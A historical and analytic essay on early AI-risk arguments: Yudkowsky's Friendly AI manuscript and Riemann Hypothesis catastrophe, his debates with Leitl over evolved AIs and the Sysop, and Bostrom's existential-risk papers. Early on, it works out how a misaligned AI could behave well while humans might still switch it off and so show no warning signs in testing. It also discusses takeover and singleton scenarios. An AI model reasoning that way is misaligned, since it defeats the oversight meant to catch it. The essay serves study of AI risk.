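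### What a small gain is worth

To take invented numbers, suppose an AI has a 0.9000 chance of finding a proof with the computers it already has, and converting the whole solar system into computers would raise the chance to 0.9001. A proof counts as 1 and no proof as 0.

| What the AI values | Leave the solar system alone | Convert it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a proof exists | 0.9000 | 0.9001 | Converts it |
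| That the person who asked gets a proof, if conversion kills that person | 0.9000 | 0 | Leaves it |
| That the person who asked gets a proof, if the AI can keep that person alive | 0.9000 | 0.9001 | Converts it |
| A proof, and also the survival of humanity, worth 1,000 | 1,000.9000 | 0.9001 | Leaves it |

An AI that values only the proof would use up the solar system to raise its chance of success by one in ten thousand, or even one in a trillion, because it gives human lives no weight.

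Keeping only the most immediate reason for the request protects only the mathematician who made it. An AI that has to deliver the proof to her cannot kill everyone, but it can keep her alive in a small room and use everything else. To protect other people, it has to keep more of her reasons, including that she cares about them. The exact weight given to humanity's survival then hardly matters. With these numbers, the AI would leave the solar system alone if humanity's survival were worth only a little more than one ten-thousandth of a proof. The danger is that the designers forget to include something, which then gets a weight of zero.

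With the same numbers, testing might miss the problem. Suppose that if the AI tries to convert the solar system, people have a chance *q* of switching it off before it finds a proof. Trying is then worth (1 − *q*) × 0.9001, which is less than 0.9000 if *q* is above about 0.00011, or one chance in 9,000. An AI that understood its position would therefore behave well for as long as people had even a slight chance of stopping it. Yudkowsky expected a friendly AI that didn't look far enough ahead to show warning signs in the laboratory, but an AI with the wrong supergoal might show none.

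Yudkowsky did not regard convergent subgoals as "a killer problem". He argued that they could not overthrow friendly supergoals because the AI judges every action by those supergoals. He also dismissed the idea that curiosity, once useful to a Friendly AI, might become more interesting to it than friendliness. He thought this projected a human weakness onto a machine, because humans repeat what gives them pleasure and his AI would not feel pleasure.

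Habits worried Yudkowsky slightly more, and he illustrated them with a mistake no human would make. A programmer asks the AI the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. One day she asks at 7:13, and it replies "Six-thirteen" because it has learned always to begin with "six". He expected the AI to see the danger of such habits and guard against them. All this applies to a machine that actually chooses by his formula. He contrasted his design with neural networks, in which repeated reward can strengthen one pattern at the expense of others. The leading AI companies now build their systems from neural networks.

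### Leitl on evolving AIs

Leitl had started questioning the plan months before the manuscript appeared. In September 2000, in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (Leitl 2000), he wrote that people who trusted a superintelligence to save them from other dangers would merely "vanish in the maw of the Behemoth". He asked how anybody could predict what a seed AI would become after growing by many orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that he did not intend to predict it in detail. He argued that anyone can tell a skyscraper from a hut without predicting how every molecule in the skyscraper behaves, and said he would start the AI well inside the region of friendly minds. Another member, Matt Gingell, pointed out that this assumes a mind that starts in the middle of the region will stay there, as if something kept pulling it back. Samantha Atkins wrote that she, and apparently many others, did not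 find the arguments so far fully convincing.

The skyscraper comparison does not answer Leitl's objection, because a skyscraper does not redesign itself. Yudkowsky needed to show that a friendly AI would choose to remain friendly each time it redesigned itself, and this became one of the manuscript's main subjects.

Leitl's next objection applied however an AI was designed. On 30 April 2001, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted, he wrote that he did not care what AIs wanted if they were big, fast, growing exponentially and had agendas of their own. He thought they soon would have such agendas if they were subject to evolution. The next day he described how this might happen. In his scenario, hardware improves much faster than human programming, so the world fills with powerful, well-connected computers running bad software. Somebody finds a way to breed programs that use the machines far better,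 and breeds an AI with it. Once the AI gets into the network, by accident or on purpose, people lose control and may die as "a simple side effect of the new ecology's metabolism". Leitl wanted people to become uploads first so that they could keep up, but he conceded that this was harder. A brain has no tidy design to copy, and a program that imitated its neurons one by one would run many orders of magnitude less efficiently than an AI that had evolved on the same hardware.

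Yudkowsky replied to the April message with four links to the manuscript. He also accused people who wanted to stop AI of rejecting a definite 20 per cent risk of extinction in favour of a 1 per cent chance of complete safety and a 99 per cent chance of facing a 60 per cent risk. The second option is indeed worse, with a total risk of 59.4 per cent, but Yudkowsky made up the figures, and Leitl was asking only for a delay until people were ready. Yudkowsky added that slowing down would increase the danger, partly because he wanted friendly AI to arrive before nanotechnology.

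In the linked section on evolution, Yudkowsky argues that natural selection designs things without using intelligence, and that a machine that can think about each change has little reason to try millions of random ones. He also denies that evolution automatically produces a will to live. If programmers bred AIs by their results at chess, whatever goals the AIs began with would shrink to winning at chess. They would develop an instinct to protect their pawns but not their own memory, because losing a game would be the only threat they had ever faced.

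The chess example refutes a careless version of Leitl's claim, but it doesn't apply to the method he had in mind. Leitl later wrote that the easiest route to AI was probably to let programs evolve as predators and prey, which selects directly for survival. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, even the chess player would acquire survival as a convergent subgoal if it became intelligent enough to make plans about the world.

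The two men disagreed less about the danger itself than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky concluded that undirected evolution was unsafe, and he could think of no way to make it acceptably safe. He guessed that a machine performing 10^25 operations a second might evolve a superintelligence by brute force, and that the result would probably not be friendly. He also feared that evolutionary projects might get ten times as much money as their rivals because they were academically popular. His institute would not use the method, but this would not stop others from using it, and he was relying on a friendly project to finish first.

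### The Sysop

Leitl was angriest about Yudkowsky's idea of what a friendly superintelligence might do after it finished first. In Yudkowsky's "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator who runs a computer network, a superintelligence serves as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Just as an ordinary operating system stops one program from writing over another's memory, the Sysop would stop one person from killing, hurting or altering another without consent, by making such acts physically impossible. People could do as they liked with their own share of matter, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get something like an error message. Yudkowsky called the Sysop "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

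The first friendly superintelligence would develop nanotechnology, build or become the Sysop, and offer everyone then alive a choice between staying on Earth and uploading. Each person who uploaded would get one six-billionth of the solar system. To stop people from becoming poor by making too many copies of themselves, the Sysop might require anyone who created a new person to provide enough matter for that person to live on.

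Yudkowsky argued for a single enforcer by considering what would happen without one. Many superintelligences might each run their own territory under their own rules, as in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998), where most people live as software in self-governing communities. If attack is easier than defence at the limits of technology, one of these rulers will eventually be an aggressor and take everything that is not already well defended. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If defence is easier, a cruel ruler can create and torture trillions of conscious beings, and nobody outside can get in to stop it.

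The dilemma is serious, but he assumed that there would be many territories, with rulers varied enough for a monster to turn up. He also insisted that the Friendly AI, not the programmers, should decide whether to set up a Sysop. It would do so only if it concluded that this would have the best consequences, and it would choose something else if it turned out that no single entity could be trusted with so much power.

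In May 2002 Leitl tried to estimate how many resources the Sysop would need. He reasoned that a mature civilisation uses all its matter and energy, so the Sysop would have to take its share from the citizens. It would need a warden to watch each citizen, and each warden would have to be cleverer than the cleverest citizen to avoid being outwitted. It would also have to model the whole world to find out which actions led to harm later. If it also tried to shape people's desires so that they never wanted to hurt anybody, it would need still more computing. He estimated off the cuff that the system would take at least about 90 per cent of all available resources, and called it "a very expensive evil".

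Yudkowsky replied the same day that nobody had proposed policing thoughts, which he agreed would be pure evil. He said the Sysop would only have to notice when somebody tried to interfere with another person or their property, not foresee everything. He also didn't think it would matter much if the Sysop did use 90 per cent. Citizens would have 10^51 bytes of memory instead of 10^52, which he thought would feel more like a 2 per cent loss.

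Yudkowsky was right that Leitl's estimate assumed a more intrusive system than the one proposed, and Leitl did not calculate his 90 per cent figure. But Yudkowsky's 2 per cent figure makes sense only if people judge resources by the number of zeros, because a 90 per cent loss reduces that number from 52 to 51, or by about 2 per cent. This may be a fair measure for one very rich person deciding how much more memory would improve her life. But if the memory would otherwise have held more people, nine out of ten of them would never exist.

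### Whether a perfect enforcer is evil

The argument peaked over two days in June 2002, when Leitl accused Yudkowsky of planning to let a very small group write its own idea of consensus into an AI and impose it on everybody through a "despot proxy". Yudkowsky called this a gross misrepresentation. He said the AI was supposed to become an independent moral philosopher, with no more loyalty to its programmers than to anyone else. Leitl admitted that he could not criticise the details of the design because he did not know them, and complained that Yudkowsky kept sending people to "an unreadable >800 kBytes document" instead of answering direct questions. Leitl did not believe there was one right morality. He liked that nobody who enforced human agreements was omnipotent, and he did not want to see "a manmade god make a moral error of any magnitude".

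Yudkowsky answered that a moral error is no better when a group makes it. Leitl then said that he objected mainly to absolute control and absolute enforcement, which he considered "intrinsically evil" whatever the rules were. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He saw no moral difference between threatening a gunman with life in prison and making the gun fail, except that the second works better and frightens nobody. Modern societies already forbid slavery, and he could not see why making such a ban effective would make it evil.

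His examples are well chosen, because hardly anyone wants murder or slavery to remain possible. But unlike physical laws, the Sysop's rules would be someone's judgement about how people should live, and that judgement could be wrong. When states had laws protecting slavery, imperfect enforcement allowed people to hide runaways, and their disobedience helped to discredit the laws. Perfect enforcement would have made that disobedience impossible. Leitl came close to this argument when he wrote that human consensus is valuable because it adapts, and that enforcing a fixed one with an iron fist leads to stagnation.

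Yudkowsky replied that the AI would learn how people form and improve their moral views, rather than a fixed consensus, so its own views could keep improving. He added that if Leitl had a good argument against perfect enforcement, a Friendly AI would one day read it and be persuaded. This answers the objection only if the AI has turned out as intended, and Leitl was asking what would happen if it had not. But Leitl's claim that absolute enforcement is evil whatever it enforces goes too far, and he gave little reason to accept it for a rule against torture.

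By then Yudkowsky regretted having brought up the Sysop. He wrote that it was one guess about what a Friendly AI might do, and was logically separate from how to build one. He had already stopped talking about it, and people were still arguing about it only because of his older writings.

Leitl wanted governments to regulate research on self-improving AI until people were less vulnerable, and to discourage projects that approached human-level intelligence, though he thought AIs at the level of insects and small mammals were fairly safe. He believed secret projects were unlikely to succeed because the work was too hard to do in secret. Yudkowsky asked him repeatedly how a ban would work, and how millions of people could become uploads before anyone used the same computing power to build an AI. Leitl had once sketched a plan in which a few uploads would refrain from improving themselves while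 they brought others in. He now called that plan idiotic and said he had no specific scenario to replace it.

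## 2002: Badly programmed superintelligence in the paper on existential risks

On 20 April 2001, two days after Yudkowsky released the first version of his manuscript, the Foresight Institute opened a weekend gathering in Palo Alto, California. The institute, chaired by Eric Drexler, tried to prepare people for molecular nanotechnology. Bostrom spoke at one of the small side sessions. His talk was subtitled "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong", according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015).

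These meetings had covered dangerous AI before. In May 2000 the AI developer Peter Voss led a session on the risks of "run-away AI". According to the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), he asked participants to assume that human-level AI would probably arrive within 5 to 30 years, and that it could redesign itself and reprogram its main goals. In 2001 the Singularity Institute had its own hour on the Saturday evening, according to the Foresight Institute's schedule (2001).

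Three weeks after the talk, Bostrom (2001) offered the Extropians list "a presentable version" of the paper in *Existential Risks*, with a spoiler warning for anyone attending a Berlin conference where he would present it again. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note on Foresight's website, Bostrom asked for comments and wondered whether the text might become a Foresight white paper. He noted that he had paid particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology.

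It became a journal article instead, published in March 2002 by the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. In February, Hal Finney was trying to list the most likely ways for humanity to die out within a century, and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute recommended the paper to him as "one of the more definitive works in this area". Atkins had an interest in the paper, since Bostrom thanks him in the acknowledgements, along with Hanson and John Leslie, a philosopher who had written a book on human extinction. Bostrom had touched up the paper after September 2001, as shown by a footnote in which he approves of how American defence priorities had shifted since that month's attacks.

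### The sixth box

Bostrom begins *Existential Risks* by sorting risks of every kind by scope (how many people a risk threatens) and intensity (how badly it would affect each of them). Three levels of scope and two of intensity make six categories, and he gives an example for five of them.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
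| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |

The X marks existential risk. Probability is a third measure, which he leaves out of the grid.

Bostrom uses "terminal" for death and for anything else that irreversibly cripples people's chances of living the sort of life they want, such as life imprisonment for one person or permanent enslavement for a people. He similarly defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or do drastic and lasting damage to what such life could become. Ten years of Nazi-style rule over the whole world would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. A small nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not qualify either, though it might be terminal for the cities it struck.

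The definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than human beings. This makes no practical difference for an asteroid, but a superintelligence would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. If it killed all humans and survived, Earth-originating intelligent life might not have ended. This problem arises more than once in Bostrom's classification.

Bostrom counts a danger as an existential risk if it has only some probability, on present evidence, of ending in permanent disaster. Nobody has to show that the disaster is physically possible. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the first test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on the knowledge they have at the time. He also counts nuclear war, as long as nobody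 can be sure that humanity would survive it.

### Why trial and error fails

People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents mostly by suffering them. After an existential disaster, nobody is left who can apply the lesson. Bostrom concludes that people have to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them before any of them happens.

He gives three reasons to expect them to do this badly. Their institutions and fears developed in response to disasters that humanity survived, so both may be out of proportion to existential risks. Protection against extinction is also a global public good. Everyone benefits from it no matter who provides it, so each country has reason to leave the work to others. Finally, much of the loss would fall on future generations, and its size depends on how heavily one discounts their welfare.

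The argument about learning is sound for the disaster itself, but people can sometimes learn from a smaller accident with the same cause. Bostrom grants this in a footnote, noting that impacts by small meteors help to estimate the chance of a large one, but he thinks most of the serious risks have no precedent. With superintelligence, whether people could learn from a smaller accident depends on whether a machine's bad programming would become apparent while it was still weak. Yudkowsky was counting on early warnings from the laboratory, though he also told designers to plan as if they would get no second chance. Bostrom's reasoning supports planning that way but gives no reason to expect early warnings.

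### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. He took the names from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang, and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. For example, a terrorist might release microscopic robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere.

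In a crunch, people live on but never reach "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours. For example, civilisation might collapse, and the survivors might find that their ancestors had already burned the easily reached coal and oil.

In a shriek, humanity reaches a posthuman future, but one that realizes only an extremely narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. For example, the first uploaded mind might improve itself until nobody could resist it, then stop everyone else from uploading and run the world as it liked.

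In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything worth having. Bostrom's main example is competition between minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Minds that spend resources only on productive activities outcompete the rest.

Three of these definitions mention posthumanity, so Bostrom assumes that becoming posthuman is a large part of what people have to lose. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe the first wave of research on existential risk as explicitly transhumanist. Their title comes from Bostrom's remark that history's worst wars and plagues are "mere ripples" compared with existential disasters. His paper fits their description, since by his definitions a peaceful and contented world that kept the technology of 2002 for ever would be an existential disaster. He accepts this, writing that without technology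 the chances of avoiding existential risk would be nil. That is true by definition, and it should not persuade anyone who doesn't want a posthuman future. Such readers can still object to being killed, so the bangs matter even to people who reject the rest of his classification.

### Fourth of eleven

Bostrom lists the bangs in this order:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
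3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo")
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as an accelerator experiment that destroys the planet
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

He writes that he tried to rank them "roughly in order of how probable they are" to cause extinction, but meant the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion. Superintelligence had held the same place on the list since at least June 2001, nearly a year before the list appeared in print.

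The caveat is necessary because the evidence behind the entries varies enormously. Bostrom can cite a frequency for asteroids. A body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or about one chance in 5,000 per century, and most such impacts would probably be too small to cause human extinction. For engineered diseases, he can cite a recent accident in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. He has no comparable evidence for superintelligence. Ranking it above both is a legitimate judgement, but he does not explain it.

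Bostrom also gives superintelligence little space, with an entry of fewer than ninety words. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology gets three paragraphs, and he returns to it near the end with a detailed case for attacking a country that rejects controls on the technology. He has no comparable plan for a country or company that is about to build a superintelligence carelessly.

### The entry and its source

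Bostrom gives this risk three sentences and a reference. He writes that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, if its great intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so. They might, for example, elevate a subgoal to a supergoal. In his illustration, they tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He refers readers to Friendly AI 0.9 for further analysis.

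The words "badly programmed" were Bostrom's own, from his 1999 posts. The example is Yudkowsky's Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, including the solar system and the explanation in terms of subgoals and supergoals. Bostrom posted to the list 24 days after the manuscript's release, and it is unclear whether his talk included the example.

Bostrom rewrote the example for people who had never heard of the conjecture or "computronium". In Yudkowsky's version, the AI exterminates humanity, and he then remarks that this would probably defeat the original request as well. Bostrom ends instead with the death of the person who asked the question. This short ending lets an outsider see that something is wrong with the machine's priorities, because the only person known to want the answer will never hear it.

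Bostrom's shorter version is less exact than Yudkowsky's, which separated two causes of the catastrophe. An AI might have the right supergoals but not look far enough ahead, or its programmers might have made the proof itself a supergoal. Bostrom first describes the second cause, in which the programmers promote a subgoal to a supergoal. But he then writes that "we tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it complies", which sounds like someone giving an order to a finished machine. A machine that solves problems because people ask it to already has a higher goal, such as doing what they want, so its mistake would be one of foresight. To be consistent with Bostrom's previous sentence, "tell" has to mean that the makers build the problem into the machine as its final purpose. A reader who misses this may conclude that the danger lies in careless requests.

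Yudkowsky also told the story for a different reason. He used it as an objection to answer, whereas Bostrom used it in the journal as an example of how the world might end. Early in the manuscript, Yudkowsky attributes the story to a sceptic who doubts that anyone can define friendliness. He replies that it has emotional force only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, knows that the AI is behaving badly. He argues that people judge this using some complicated inner understanding, and that if programmers could build an AI that fully shared it, they might not have to compromise on the design. Later he returns to the catastrophe and assures readers that competent programmers would avoid it. Bostrom leaves out the sceptic, the reply and the assurances.

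Bostrom does not say why he left out the assurances, though anyone who followed his reference would have found them. The omission does little harm to the argument. Yudkowsky had shown at most that a competent team using his methods would avoid the error, and an estimate of the risk has to include the possibility that an incompetent team builds the first superintelligence.

Leaving out the design theory was a more serious omission, because Yudkowsky's account of convergent subgoals explains why an AI with almost any final goal could benefit from more matter and energy. Without it, a reader may think that only machines that do mathematics pose this danger.

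Yudkowsky and Bostrom also differed on which mistake would be fatal. Yudkowsky divided the problem into content (what a friendly AI should decide in a particular case), acquisition (its ability to learn this) and structure (whatever makes it want to learn). He thought only structure was unique to friendly AI. In his view, programmers were nearly certain to get some of the content wrong, but a well-structured AI would help them correct it. In Bostrom's entry, the makers give the machine its goals, and a mistake in the goals is fatal. Someone who had read only Bostrom would try to specify the goals more carefully. Yudkowsky considered this hopeless unless the machine also wanted to find out where the specification was wrong.

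### What the entry takes for granted

Bostrom himself acknowledges one assumption when he writes "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He gives his reasons for expecting such power later, in the passage on uploads. An upload might improve itself repeatedly, and if this happened suddenly, one mind might become superhuman while everybody else stayed roughly as they were. It could then invent new technologies or perfect designs for nanotechnology. The same reasoning would apply to an AI. Bostrom does not argue that the improvement would be sudden, but his reasoning depends on it, because a mind that took thirty years to improve would give other people and machines time to respond.

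Yudkowsky had a good reason to assume a very fast rise, but the reason does not carry over to Bostrom's paper. He compared the designer of a friendly AI to someone planning a toll bridge. A cautious planner assumes half the expected traffic when forecasting revenue, but ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks, when designing the bridge. Yudkowsky therefore told designers to plan for a very fast rise, and for an AI with its own nanotechnology, since a design that is safe under those conditions should be safe under milder ones. But ranking dangers by probability requires knowing how likely those conditions are. Yudkowsky did also believe that a very fast rise was the most likely course of events, and he referred readers to another of his papers for the argument. Bostrom's ranking requires some belief of this kind, but he does not defend it.

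The phrase "the first superintelligent entity" implies a second assumption, that this machine would have no comparable rivals. If several groups built comparable machines at about the same time, one with a disastrous goal would have to deal with the others before it could take the solar system apart. Anders Sandberg had made a similar point on the Extropians list in 1999. Having many machines would not guarantee safety. Yudkowsky's cautious assumptions include a world with millions of AIs, in which a single unfriendly one can still do severe damage. Bostrom was ranking causes of extinction, though, and severe damage is less than that.

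Bostrom's example also assumes that the machine keeps its goal. He had defended this assumption on the list in 1999, but he neither states it nor argues for it here. Voss had asked his session in 2000 to assume that an AI could reprogram its main goals, which suggests one way to lose control of a machine that began with good ones. In Bostrom's example, the machine is dangerous because it keeps its goal and goes on calculating, even though it may fully understand that its makers wanted something else.

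The remaining claim is that people could make this mistake, and that everyone could die if the machine were powerful enough, unopposed and constant in its purpose. That possibility meets Bostrom's standard for including superintelligence on the list of risks, but it doesn't justify ranking it fourth.

### Superintelligence in the rest of the paper

Bostrom also lists "flawed superintelligence" second among the shrieks, after the upload that takes over the world. He describes it in one sentence, saying that a badly programmed superintelligence might take over and carry out the faulty goals it was mistakenly given. This is almost the same scenario as the one he lists among the bangs. For the shriek, he seems to mean a case in which something of value survives, though very little, but he gives no example.

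The next shriek is a repressive world government, which could arise without any programming error. Bostrom suggests that a small group might form such a government if they controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. The posthuman world would then reflect "only the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". Whether that would be a disaster depends on what they valued. In 1999 he had treated the designers' freedom to choose a machine's values as the solution, provided that they chose well. By 2002 he saw that this freedom could be dangerous even if the machine did exactly what its designers intended. A few months after the paper appeared, Leitl accused Yudkowsky of planning something of this sort.

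Two footnotes add further cases, and both are slightly out of place. One is attached to the last entry under crunches, "something unforeseen". In it, Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and doubts whether this "could count as a whimper". He presumably meant a crunch, since that is the class in which people survive but never become posthuman. The version of *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) on his website has a corrected figure for the Hiroshima bomb but still has "whimper".

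Bostrom writes in a footnote that a machine that held people back would produce a crunch only if it were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. Otherwise the outcome would be a shriek. This implies that a superintelligence built by people might count as their posthuman successor, even though another footnote defines posthumans as beings that "we might one day be able to become". If a machine that imprisons humanity can count as a successor, it is hard to see why one that kills everyone could not. The catastrophe with the mathematical problem would then also be a shriek, because intelligent life would continue in the form of a very large calculating machine. Bostrom lists it as a bang, as most readers surely would, but his definitions do not clearly support that classification.

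The other footnote concerns a war between humans and a population of robots of roughly human ability. The roboticist Kevin Warwick had defended this scenario in *March of the Machines* (1997), and Bostrom notes that it was common in the mass media. He thinks it extremely unlikely. He attaches the note to the shrieks without explaining why, though extermination by robots would be a bang.

Bostrom gives part of a reason later, when he warns of a "good-story bias". People judge how realistic a future is partly by how familiar it seems, and films and novels have made some futures more familiar than others. Stories need a struggle that the heroes might win, so people may underrate the probability of sudden extinction and overrate that of invasions by monsters or robot warriors. This bias is a reason to distrust intuitions about a robot war, but it doesn't show that the probability of one is extremely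 small. The difference in ability is a better reason to separate the two scenarios, because robots no cleverer than people would have to fight for what they wanted and could lose, while the machine in Bostrom's main example wins without a real war.

In the appendix, Bostrom sets out in eleven steps how competition might gradually eliminate everything people value, and he suggests superintelligence as a possible remedy. With enough resources, uploads and machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly, which would greatly speed up evolution. Minds that spent part of their resources on "hobbies", meaning any activity that is less than fully productive, would fall behind. A society could protect them by taxing everyone else, but it would then lose ground to societies that did not. The only way to prevent this might be a singleton, a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation.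 His two examples are a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence, and for the second he again cites Yudkowsky's manuscript.

Bostrom calls the eleven steps a suggestive narrative and does not claim to prove anything. Even so, they are in tension with his account of the shrieks. A singleton can end the competition because no rival can oppose it, but for the same reason no one could correct it if its goals were wrong. Bostrom notes that a singleton need not be a monolith and could contain many different independent groups. This answers the fear of uniformity but does not help if the agent at the top is the flawed superintelligence from earlier in the paper. He nevertheless considers superintelligence worth having early and lists it among the technologies that could reduce other risks.

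### A quarter or more

Bostrom estimates the probability of an existential disaster from all causes together, but not from superintelligence or any other single cause. In his subjective opinion, it would be "misguided" to put this probability below 25 per cent, and the best estimate might be considerably higher. He sets no date by which the disaster would have to happen.

Suppose that the ranking of the bangs is right and that only one of them can be the disaster that ends intelligent life. Badly programmed superintelligence then accounts for at most a quarter of the total probability of a bang, because three others are at least as likely. If that total were 20 per cent, for instance, the share for superintelligence could be 5 per cent or a tiny fraction of 1 per cent, since the ranking sets no lower limit. The flawed superintelligence listed among the shrieks would be an additional risk.

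Bostrom describes two ways to estimate the total risk. The direct way is to give each disaster a probability and subtract the sum from one, which leaves the chance of success. This works if each figure is the chance that this particular disaster is the one that happens, but not if the figures are for separate dangers, any of which might occur first. With two independent dangers of 40 per cent each, subtraction gives a 20 per cent chance of escaping both, when the correct figure is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. Bostrom does not do the calculation, so the problem does not affect his result.

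The indirect way is to reason from general facts about the world. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations, perhaps because such civilisations usually destroy themselves. Bostrom thinks this tells us little, because the improbable step may equally well lie in our past, in the origin of life or of complex cells. He believes that the Doomsday Argument does not apply to our situation. He puts more weight on his own argument about computer simulations, which he thinks rules out many of the hopeful futures. He says he has no room to explain how these considerations combine with the direct ones, so readers cannot check the 25 per cent figure, which reports his opinion after some years of thinking about the subject. He adds that the subject would deserve very serious attention even at 1 per cent, so his case for studying it does not depend on the higher figure.

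### Maxipok

Because the stakes are so large, Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He distinguishes this from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Following maximin would mean people should spend their remaining time at parties, because some risk of extinction will always remain and the worst case is therefore the same whatever they do.

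Maxipok does not distinguish between okay outcomes. Suppose one policy has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and producing a mediocre future, worth 10 on some scale, while another has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and producing a splendid one, worth 100. If disaster is worth nothing, their expected values are 9 and 80, but someone following maxipok would still choose the first. The rule works well when okay outcomes differ little in value compared with the gap between them and disaster. Bostrom offers it only as a way of getting priorities straight, and says that there are other moral aims.

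A superintelligence might destroy humanity, or it might protect people against nanotechnology and war. Under the maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, people should build one only if doing so raises that probability overall. The paper does not give the separate probabilities needed to apply the rule, so it leaves open what to do about superintelligence.

### The revision of 2013

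Bostrom later replaced both the grid and the four classes. In the new grid, scope extends to risks that affect all future generations, and severity has three levels, from imperceptible to crushing. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) also replaces "posthumanity" with "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. The old and new classes correspond roughly as follows.

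| 2002 | 2013 | What happens in the new class |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Crunches | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches it |
| Shrieks | Flawed realization | Humanity reaches it in a way that permanently wastes most of the possible value |
| Whimpers | Partly flawed realization, partly subsequent ruination | Good beginnings decay because of how they came about, or a later disaster ruins them |

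The new terms are less tied to transhumanism, although a comfortable world without advanced technology still counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom is more open about the role of values. He says that the first two classes are purely descriptive, but that identifying a flawed realization or a ruined future requires judging what is worth having. He also gives his probabilities a time limit, writing that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the present century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question. He no longer ranks the separate causes and still gives no figure for AI.

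The revision makes the status of the machine clearer. By "humanity" Bostrom now means Earth-originating intelligent life, and by "intelligent" he means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. A superintelligence would meet this definition. If it killed everyone and went on to master nature, humanity in this sense would have reached technological maturity, and the outcome would be a flawed realization. His example of a flawed realization is a future in which machines replace biological minds but have no conscious experience. Such a future can be as great a loss as extinction, so the classification does not affect how hard people should try to prevent it, but it does affect how estimates of extinction risk should be read. An informal poll of experts that Bostrom cites gave a median estimate of 19 per cent that the human species would go extinct by 2100. That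 figure would include extinction caused by a superintelligence, even where Bostrom would classify the outcome differently.

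## 2003: The argument of "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence"

In 2002, Bostrom included three sentences on badly programmed superintelligence in his list of ways humanity might go extinct. The next year he published a six-page paper on superintelligence, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in a volume of proceedings from an institute for systems research and cybernetics. He described it as a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas", but it has a definite argument. He argues that a superintelligence would be far more powerful than any earlier invention, need not resemble a human being, and could think about ethics better than people can. Its makers would still have to choose its top goal, and humanity's whole future might depend on their choice.

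### What counts as a superintelligence

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that far surpasses people in fields including "scientific creativity, general wisdom, and social skills". It could run on one computer or a network of them, or consist of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Bostrom (1998) had used nearly the same definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, with "much smarter than" instead of "vastly outperforms".

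The 2003 version adds that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov by a single point in 1997, is not a superintelligence. It could only play chess, and even at that it was not vastly better than the best humans. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he considers them too loosely integrated to be intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

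Bostrom does not say how closely the parts of an intellect must work together, though networked computers can qualify as a superintelligence and a network of people cannot. This makes a company staffed entirely by fast AIs hard to classify, but the classification matters little to the argument because such a company could be just as dangerous as a single machine.

The phrase "general wisdom" is harder to interpret. Few people would call someone wise who sacrificed humanity to a worthless aim. If wisdom includes caring about the right things, every superintelligence is good by definition, and the paperclip-making machine that Bostrom goes on to describe would not be a superintelligence. He must mean something narrower, such as good judgement about what will happen and what will work. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) removed the ambiguity by using "intelligence" to mean roughly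 "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning".

### How it differs from other inventions

Bostrom lists eight ways in which superintelligence would be unlike other technologies. Five concern power and speed:

- It might be the last invention people need to make.
- It would speed up progress in every other field. Bostrom expects it to develop cures for ageing and disease, self-copying space probes, uploading, fine control of human moods and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely.
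- It would lead to still more advanced superintelligence, through better hardware and changes to its own program.
- Copies would cost almost nothing once the first one existed.
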